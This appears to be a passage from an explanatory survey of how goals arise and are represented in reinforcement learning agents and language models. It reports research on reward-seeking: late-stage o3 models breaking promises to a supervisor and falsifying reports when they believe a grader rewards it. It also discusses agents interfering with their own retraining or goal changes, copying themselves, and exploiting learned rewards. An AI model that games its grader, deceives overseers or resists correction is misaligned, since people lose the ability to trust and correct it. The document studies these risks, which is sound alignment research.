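A simplified version that used tables instead of neural networks explored in the same way in a four-room maze and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that this exploration depends on a compressed description of the states, not on a neural network. They also cite later work that found similar exploration in locomotion and in tasks with several agents. The theory is still incomplete, because the proof that similarity falls treats the goal's list as fixed, and nothing guarantees that the successful route will come to look like the goal, although it did in the experiments.

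### Choosing what to practise

An agent that has to reach a distant target could also pick its own practice goals. *DISCOVER* (2025) chooses goals in the direction of the target, which it estimates from what the agent has already learned. The paper bounds the time until the agent can reach the target in terms of the target's initial distance from the agent, regardless of how many other goals exist. This matters in a large space, where an agent that practised every goal would spend most of its time on goals that don't help it reach the target.

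Without a target, the agent needs another way to choose. If it simply picked the goal with the highest value, it would go to the nearest one again and again. Gershman proposes expected prediction error, which measures how much better than expected the agent would do if it pursued a goal. For a goal g, it is the discounted sum of future TD errors:

U_g(s) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

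Here V_g is the true value of the agent's policy for that goal and V̂_g is the agent's estimate, which stays fixed during the calculation. The sum reduces to a difference because all the later estimates cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping.

Suppose the robot is in room 3, all its estimates are 0, and it would take the shortest route to any room it chose. Rooms 2 and 4 then score 1, rooms 1 and 5 score 0.9, and room 6 scores 0.81. The robot practises the nearest rooms first. As its estimates for them become accurate, their scores fall to 0 and it practises the next nearest. A room it cannot reach scores 0 from the start.

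This order depends on low starting estimates. If all the estimates started at 1, room 6 would score 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, and the robot would prefer rooms 2 and 4, which score 0, even if it had visited them many times. Optimistic starting estimates help Koenig and Simmons's agent explore, but they would discourage this robot from exploring.

A robot that chose goals only for their positive surprises would also stop choosing to deliver medicines once it could do so perfectly. Gershman therefore suggests a weighted sum, αV_g + (1 − α)U_g, so that goals remain worth pursuing after they stop producing surprises.

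*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* separates curiosity about predictions, which requires no goals, from the motivation to master goals the agent sets itself. Expected prediction error belongs to the second kind. Expected prediction error also treats good and bad surprises differently, whereas an agent rewarded for the size of its errors might seek out unpleasant surprises.

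Gershman finds some support in children's play for the idea that people choose goals from which they can learn. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for a higher one. Most took the easy pencil when an adult asked them to fetch one, but they tended to jump when invited to make up a game. However, they may have jumped simply because it was fun.

The main difficulty is that the agent doesn't know V_g. If it did, it could correct its estimate immediately and would expect no further surprise. It therefore needs a separate way to predict which goals it is about to get better at. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and leaves open whether it would work with a very large number of goals.

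### Learning from people

Human data can solve the problem of finding the first reward without any of this. In Koenig's row of 20 states, one recording of someone walking to the goal contains 19 steps and replaces an average of 786,430 random steps. If the agent goes through the recording backwards, replacing each old value entirely with the new one, it gets the correct value for every state on the route in one pass. It needs only the recorded states, actions and rewards, with no goal variable.

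A little human help can be enough. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first could not train their robot arm to lift the box, even with relabelling. The arm learned the task after they recorded one state in which it was already holding the box and started half the training attempts from that state. They later found that they didn't need the recording if they included some easier goals, with the target on the table.

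The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* found that every working robot it examined had needed people to program knowledge into it, which took human effort and made the robot less independent.

Demonstrations exist only for things somebody can already do. A chemist who wants a molecule nobody has made cannot show an agent how to make it, but can give the agent a description of the molecule as its goal.

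## Goals that form inside agents trained only on reward

A designer who cannot demonstrate a task or describe its result may still be able to reward an agent for doing it. The agent is then given no description of an outcome to aim at. But training changes the agent's network in ways that nobody specifies in advance, and one of those changes could give the agent a goal.

### What reward does during training

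Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that agents trained on reward usually won't have reward itself as their goal, because reward shapes the computations inside an agent without necessarily becoming what the agent aims at. The essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment.

REINFORCE, one of the simplest of these methods, shows what Turner means. Suppose an agent in room 3 of the corridor steps right with probability

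p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is a number stored in its network. If it steps right and the return that follows is G, training makes the change

θ ← θ + α·G·(1 − p)

With θ = 0, the agent steps right half the time. For G = 0.81 and a learning rate α of 1, θ rises to 0.405 and p, the probability of stepping right, rises to 0.60. Only the update rule uses G, so once training stops, the agent keeps stepping right at the same rate even if it is never rewarded again.

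Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes and that it could press the button itself. But training has never strengthened a computation that aims at the button, so the robot has no motive to press it. If the robot has come to care about tidying, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of tidying.

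Turner rejects the objection that training should favour agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the world, an agent that wants to reach red things earns as much reward as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that try to maximise the spread of their genes.

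Another objection comes from the theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy. If value iteration runs long enough, the agent will eventually learn to go to a large reward, even one on the other side of the world. Turner answers that this requires thorough exploration, and a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

These replies show that an agent trained on reward need not seek reward, but they don't show that it is unlikely to. Turner allows several exceptions. If an agent is already thinking about reward when it succeeds, training can strengthen those thoughts. Training on many different tasks might do the same, since thoughts about reward could help with all of them while a skill like grasping trash helps with one. Turner also left out language models, which have read about rewards and graders before their reinforcement learning begins.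 And people, the best example of general learners, do care about pleasure to some extent. Turner thinks most people, if they had to choose, would take the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over eating it without enjoying it.

### Agents that follow a changing reward

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that even a model-free method can produce an agent that optimises reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull left. If the rewards then swap, it keeps pulling left until further training corrects it. A network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as input and has trained through many swaps, pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, without any change to its weights.

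A training method with no model and no goal can still produce a network that adapts to reward as it acts, much as evolution, which doesn't plan, produced people who do. But Branwen's example doesn't show that the network represents reward as a goal. A fixed rule that switches levers after five failures in a row would do just as well there, without predicting the reward from either lever.

Turner later agreed that an agent optimises reward if it chooses mainly by explicit search, simulating its options and scoring the results with an explicit reward criterion. This describes AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation. Turner doesn't think it describes AlphaZero as a whole, although AlphaZero also searches. The opposing view is that AlphaZero picks moves for their estimated chance of winning, and winning is what earns its reward.

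Whether AlphaZero optimises reward depends partly on the position. It meets Turner's condition near the end of a game, when its search reaches finished games, but in the opening its decisions mix direct and amortised optimisation. PlaNet more clearly optimises reward, or at least predicted reward, because it scores every plan with its reward predictor.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A network's internal activity can give more direct evidence of what it has learned. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

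The agent had trained for 250 million steps without a model or a built-in search. Its network has three layers and repeats its computation three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues investigated them in four steps:

1. They guessed what a planning agent would need to keep track of. For each square, this was the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each had five possible answers, the four directions and "never".
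2. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read these answers from the 32 numbers. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so the network itself had worked out much of the answer.
3. They read the answers for the whole board at once. The arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made it wait for five steps before moving, its routes became better predictions of what it went on to do.
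4. They edited the plans. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for a direction at the start of the long one.

An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded over 200 puzzles of each kind. For comparison, the last column gives the range of success rates across the three layers for random edits of similar size.

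| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 | 28–34 |
| A box's | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 4–32 |

The result for a box's route in the first layer is the weakest, since random edits there worked 32% of the time. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent uses these patterns to decide where to go. The patterns also appeared in training around the time the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra time to think.

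Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) reports implicit planning by model-free agents that forage for food in large simulated arenas.

The Sokoban plans do well on the three tests for an explicit goal representation. An engineer can locate them, the agent acts on them, and editing them redirects the agent without retraining. They resemble the subgoals that SHARSA chooses because they describe where boxes will go next, though the agent was not designed to form them.

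The edits changed how the agent reached a solution, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. Bush and colleagues did not identify a variable for the final goal that someone could change from "boxes on targets" to "boxes in the corners". The agent may not need one, because it sees the targets in every observation and the tendency to push boxes towards them could be spread throughout its weights.

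### The coin and the cheese

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong thing. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designer rewarded.

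The name implies that the agent has a goal, but its behaviour doesn't establish that. It might represent the end of the level as a destination, or it might only have a habit of running right and jumping over whatever is in the way. Either would have earned full reward in training.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, and in 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues, including Turner, studied the inside of one such network. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the top right part. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the simulated mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers corresponding to the maze, that tracked the cheese's position. They could draw the mouse towards a place with no cheese by editing these numbers. This control was partial because the network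 held information about the cheese's position in several places and the corner still attracted the mouse.

This comes closer to an explicit goal than the Sokoban plans do, because editing the channels changed the mouse's destination and not just its route, without retraining. But the channels might hold either the mouse's target or its perception of where the cheese is. If they hold its perception, the edited mouse is still seeking cheese but is wrong about where it is. Similarly, telling the corridor robot that the ward has moved to room 1 would send it to a new place, but its goal would still be to reach the ward. To change the goal itself, an experimenter would have to make the mouse seek something other than cheese.

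The usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is more varied training. If the coin appears in many different places, running right no longer reliably earns reward. This works when pursuing the mistaken target sometimes fails to earn reward during training. But if the agent's target is whatever earns reward, moving the coin won't correct it, because the agent will go to the coin wherever the designer puts it.

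### Language models and their graders

Language models make this possibility more realistic because they can reason about how someone will score their answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

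A model that does what its developer wants and a model that does what its grader rewards behave the same way when the developer and grader agree. To tell these models apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the models had no example to copy.

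Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but models often recognise such a prompt as a test. Changing only the grader's preference would have been ambiguous, because a model that learns that graders like a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please users.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish a programming task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

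| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is log(p/(1 − p)) for the first percentage minus the same quantity for the second. Unlike a simple difference, this measure isn't compressed when a percentage is close to 0 or 100. The 87% is close to the late model's normal rate of breaking its promise, so the documents' main effect was to make the model keep its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

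Højmark and colleagues also tested models on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared models from four stages of training on 14 sets of tasks, where the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law could favor different choices. On average, later models sided more with the grader against each of the others. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests that they had not simply become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to everyone. The trend was strong on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

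To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did. Versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests followed the grader much more than the original did. On one style choice, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

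### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Turner's suggestion that a broad range of tasks might favour thoughts about reward now has some theoretical support. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

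The forum post *Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a simpler model. It assumes that training makes a way of thinking more common if it leads to success more often than the alternatives. Suppose an AI model reasons about its grader in 1% of its attempts at a task, and that 60% of these attempts succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the odds of reasoning about the grader grow by half every round. After 12 rounds, the AI model reasons about its grader in 57% of attempts.

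On a single task, this growth can stop early because the direct approach gets 99% of the practice at first and may improve quickly enough to remove the grader-focused approach's advantage. With a hundred different tasks, each direct skill may improve only through practice on its own task, while skill at working out what a grader wants can improve through practice on all of them. In the model, the less often a language model reasons about reward at first, the more varied its training has to be before such reasoning takes over.

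The prediction holds only if thinking about reward helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as direct skills do. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments to check these assumptions but doesn't report any. One commenter points out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, though it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour many general skills, not only reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motivations plausible.

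### A represented goal or a disposition

The o3 results could come from an explicit goal, such as "get a high score from the grader", which the late model combines with its beliefs about what graders like. They could also come from a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways in certain situations without separately representing the result. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models in terms of computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence the models' actions. A late o3 model might have many of these, such as one that responds to programming tasks by favouring any style the model associates with tests.

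Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. But their experiment measures only whether behaviour follows those beliefs. Like an edit that moves the perceived cheese, it changes the model's beliefs about how to satisfy the grader without changing whether the model aims to do so. Judged by the three tests, the results show that the model uses its beliefs about the grader to choose actions, but they don't locate a separate part that holds the aim, and nobody has replaced that aim with another.

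The models' written reasoning gives some further evidence. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, an early and a late o3 model reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of transcripts. They took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%, so the written reasoning can't account for every case. Anthropic's study of Claude Fable 5, summarised by Højmark and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. It found patterns inside the model that distinguished environments by how easy they were to cheat in. When researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The model therefore uses this representation, but the representation could be a goal or only knowledge about the grader, since removing either could lower the reward.

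The most direct way to test whether a model has an explicit goal would be to edit its aim without changing its beliefs. If replacing "the grader" with "the user" in one part of the network made the model serve users across many unrelated tasks, it would have an explicit goal. If researchers had to make a separate change for each kind of task, the model would be better described as having a collection of dispositions.

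Experimenters could also block the familiar ways of pleasing a grader and leave open one that the model had never practised. A model with an explicit goal should look for the new way if it is capable enough to find it, while a model with only a disposition tied to familiar cues should fail. This evidence would be weaker, because a disposition can generalize broadly, and a model that noticed the test might hide how it would otherwise behave.

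A version of the devaluation experiments on rats could test why a model seeks approval. Researchers could use documents to convince the model that the grader still gives scores, but that nobody will use them to train, select or restrict any model. A model that valued high scores for their own sake would keep pursuing them, while one that wanted them only to avoid being retrained would have no reason to continue.

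## What explicit goals change for aligning an agent

Such experiments would matter less if an engineer could read an agent's aim directly and change it. How far that is possible depends on where the aim is. Aligning an agent means getting it to pursue what its designers want, and they can try to specify this in the reward function, the value function or a goal variable.

### Three places for an aim

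| | Reward function | Value function | Goal variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | The designer writes it, or a program learns it from people's judgements | The learning algorithm, from the rewards the agent receives | A designer, a user or another part of the agent |
| Can people read it? | Yes if it is short code, hardly if it is a trained network | Hardly, because it gives numbers without reasons | Usually if it is a sentence, picture or position, less so if it is a learned list of numbers |
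| Does a change take effect at once? | Only if the agent plans with it and looks far enough ahead | Yes, but somebody has to work out the new values | Yes, for goals the agent can already handle |
| How does it typically fail? | It rewards something the designer doesn't want | It is wrong in situations unlike the agent's experience | It doesn't mean what its label suggests, or it omits something important |

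Suppose the designer of the corridor robot decides that it should also avoid bumping into patients. She can add a penalty to the reward function, but a robot that acts on stored values will keep bumping into people until it has relearned those values. To edit them directly, she would have to adjust the value of every situation that might lead to a collision, because the value function has no entry for patients. A goal variable makes some changes very easy, but only those its format can represent. If it holds only a room number, it cannot represent the new requirement.

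### Planning with learned desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a planning agent that learns a model of the world, a prediction of immediate reward and a value function. When the agent considers a plan, it cannot use the real reward function to check how much reward the plan would bring, so it relies on its learned estimates, which Byrnes calls its desires. Afterwards, a separate learning algorithm compares the actual reward with the prediction and corrects the estimates. If the agent expected a reward of 10 and received −5, the algorithm might lower the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

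The agent therefore plans for what it has learned to value, which need not be reward. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy is rewarding. Years later, she finds out that certain signals in her brain accompany the same reward. She doesn't automatically start to want those signals. Candy already predicts the reward, so there is no error left for the algorithm to correct. Turner reached a similar conclusion, mainly about agents without a model. Byrnes still expects some agents to want reward to some degree, alongside other things.

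The correction also comes only after the agent has acted. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that this delay usually does little harm if the agent keeps learning, but that correction comes too late once the agent has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward function. An agent may also avoid the experience that would correct it, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug.

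An agent that understands its own learning algorithm may have a reason to interfere with it. If the agent wants to deliver medicines and expects an update to remove that desire, it can predict that fewer medicines will arrive. Giving an agent a goal variable doesn't solve this problem. If a robot plans to reach room 6 and knows that someone is about to change g to 1, it can predict that it won't get there. The three tests show that the robot would obey a new goal once someone had entered it, but they don't show that the robot would let anyone change its goal.

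Byrnes suggests a design that would make desires easier to read and change. The agent would learn to make perhaps dozens of separate predictions about each plan, such as how much food it would bring, and a simple rule would combine them into a score. When the agent was full, the rule could count food against a plan, with no relearning. Byrnes compares this to a steering wheel, which has to turn a car's wheels immediately. The design resembles successor features, where changing the weights changes the value of every action. Byrnes doesn't specify what the predictions should be, and his account rests on argument and comparisons with the brain, not on tests of artificial agents.

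### When a means becomes an end

Designers can also confuse value with reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this can do with a three-state example. The reward is 0 in the "common" state. An agent that tries to leave this state succeeds with probability ε on each step and reaches the "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the "terminal goal", which gives a reward of M and then sends it back to the common state.

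Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends, on average, 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns a total reward of 99 in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets the worst possible result, −1 per step.

There is no discount here, so the value V* of a state is the expected total of future rewards after subtracting the average, 0.97, from each. Only differences between values matter, so the value of the common state can be set to 0. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

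r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

where β is above 0 and at most 1. For β = 0.03, the numbers are:

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The instrumental goal is almost as valuable as the terminal goal because it is one step away from it. Under the proxy, moving on earns an average of (1.94 + 99.97)/102 = 1.00 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.94, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays there forever and gets the worst possible true reward.

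In this case the best policy changes when β passes about 2%. With M = 20 and an average wait of 15 steps, the threshold is about 13%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, is enough to change the best policy if M is large and ε is small. The danger arises in environments where the agent can rarely return to the rewarding state but can easily remain in a state that is valuable only as a step towards it.

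Potential-based shaping with V* as the potential would have been safe, because staying at the instrumental goal would add nothing to the true reward.

People can introduce the confusion unintentionally. In a common method of learning a reward function, people pick the better of two short clips, and a program fits rewards whose totals explain their choices. But someone watching a robot may prefer the clip that ends closer to success, even if neither clip contains any reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge clips by reward plus the value of the final state, and the clips show single steps from the same starting point, the program learns the value function instead of the reward function. This corresponds to β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

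*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes a remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. The program assumes that people judge clips by reward plus final value and learns a separate function for each.

Trained agents have behaved similarly. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent can return to the top of the ladder repeatedly, and it stayed there indefinitely. Conflation fits this behavior well, although Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of it is probably too strict for real learned rewards. Their theorem about slight conflation also covers only the three-state example.

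If the top of the ladder is a subgoal in an agent's plan, as in LEAP, the agent moves on to the next subgoal when it gets there. An agent with explicit subgoals loses this advantage if someone mistakes the top of the ladder for the final goal.

### Plans that only look good

Even with the right goal, a planner can choose a bad plan, because it looks for high scores and some scores are high by mistake. Suppose one plan in a hundred has a score so inflated that it beats every sound plan. A search over 10 random plans has about a 10% chance of including at least one such plan, and a search over 300 has about a 95% chance. Searching more plans therefore makes the planner much more likely to pick a bad one.

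Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found this effect in trained world models. In one task, an agent had to go through a door between two rooms and match a goal picture. The planner generated 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 whose predicted results looked most like the picture, and generated 300 more around those. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted closer matches throughout.

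After 30 rounds, the planner could no longer solve 52% of the problems for which it had earlier found a working plan. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. This share was between 14% and 68% in seven of them and at most 8% in the other six.

These planners had an explicit goal, the picture, but failed because the model's predictions were wrong. A goal variable therefore doesn't protect an agent from this kind of failure. Checking the predictions helps more. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the total movement needed between neighbouring predicted states, then penalised plans whose actions didn't match these estimates. Success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, with very little extra planning time.

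*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such errors. It calls a model exploitable if the model reverses the true order of any two policies. If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equal. The same theorem covers an imperfect reward function. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't show that a planner will find the policies that the model misranks.

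The paper also limits how bad these reversals can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any event on the next step is wrong by at most δ. Then the model and reality cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than

δ/(1 − γ)²

For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible return. For γ = 0.99 it is 10, which is 10% of the highest possible return. Small errors in a model can therefore matter much more to an agent that plans further ahead.

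Learned reward functions have the same weakness. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 2* that strong optimisation against a language model's learned reward function finds strange outputs that score highly. Developers can limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original version. Without the penalty, the result may be useless text, such as one repeated word. Byrnes argues that a more capable learner would pursue the mistaken reward competently, which would be far more dangerous, but this is a prediction about agents that do not yet exist.

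### Choosing a goal from what the agent knows

In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Seth Herd (2024) proposes that designers select an agent's goal from the concepts it has already formed, instead of trying to build the right goal out of rewards. The agent would first learn about the world by any method that works.

Herd compares this to explaining kindness to an alien who doesn't share a language with us. Giving an agent rewards is like showing the alien many examples of people helping each other, from which it might conclude that we meant something like charity. Choosing one of the agent's learned concepts as its goal is like reading the alien's mind, waiting until it thinks of kindness, and signaling that this is what we mean.

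Part of the case is that an agent can learn more from prediction than from reward, because it can learn from every detail it predicts incorrectly, while a reward is a single number. The agent's concepts may therefore be better than any a designer could create through rewards, and the designer can examine them before choosing among them. This is plausible, but when a reader asked for evidence that prediction produces better representations, Herd said he knew of no rigorous comparison.

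Herd's examples include language-model agents that receive their goals in plain words, and John Wentworth's idea of finding a search process inside a trained network and pointing it at a different concept. Byrnes describes another version in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023):

1. Train an agent until it has learned human concepts, including "human flourishing".
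2. Find the neurons that represent this concept, for example by recording which ones become active when somebody in a video uses the phrase.
3. Edit the value function so that this concept has a very high value, and let the values of other concepts fade.
4. Let the agent plan as before. It now favours plans that strongly activate the concept.

The edited link between the concept and the value function nearly passes the three tests for an explicit goal representation, since linking a different concept should redirect the agent without retraining. But a concept is vaguer than an outcome such as g = 6. Byrnes compares the edit to making someone love the moon. That person would want to protect it, but might also start collecting moon-themed trading cards.

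Byrnes calls the plan "mediocre" because he has no strong reason to believe that it would or wouldn't work. In *My AGI safety research* (2025) he still listed it as an example of one of his two general approaches to alignment.

### What can go wrong with a chosen goal

The neurons may not represent what the designer thinks. Byrnes says they might stand for "person saying the words 'human flourishing'", in which case the agent could try to produce recordings of the phrase. He suggests studying when the neurons are active and what they connect to. That would be harder for a concept such as "I am being helpful", because the designer would have to catch the agent being sincerely helpful, which looks the same from outside as pretending. Herd accepts that the neurons' meaning may also change later if any part of the network keeps learning. Similarly, g = 6 would send the corridor robot to the wrong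 ward if someone renumbered the rooms in its map.

A correct description of a goal can still leave out things that people take for granted. Van Roy's example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Similarly, an agent that values human flourishing might stop people from using technology to change themselves, because the result would look less human. Reward functions can be taken just as literally, so this problem isn't specific to goals. Herd favours a more modest goal, roughly "do what I mean, and check with me", which leaves people able to correct mistakes. Van Roy similarly suggests that the genie granting Midas's wish should have asked whether he meant food too.

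In an experiment that seems relevant but doesn't test this directly, Anthropic's researchers amplified the part of Claude's internal activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The trained language model then described itself as the bridge and mentioned it in answers to almost any question. Changing one concept can evidently dominate a model's behaviour. But Herd, replying to comments on *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, distinguishes this steering from choosing a goal, because it doesn't act on a part of the system that represents goals.

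Finally, the rest of the agent may have other aims, so Herd's claim that choosing goals in this way removes the worry about training a system with unintended goals is too strong. Byrnes expects that if a real agent valued only human flourishing, it might neglect to recharge its batteries, since it couldn't work out every useful step from scratch. It would have to store some value for useful habits, such as keeping a to-do list, and might later pursue these at the expense of human flourishing. It would then be making the mistake Marklund and colleagues describe, treating a means as an end. Byrnes hopes that the value stored for these habits would stay weaker than the goal they serve.

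Language-model agents already combine explicit goals with tendencies from training. Anyone can read and replace the goal in an agent's prompt. But whether the late o3 model kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. Its instructions were the same whichever belief it held, so reading them would not have revealed how much the grader mattered.
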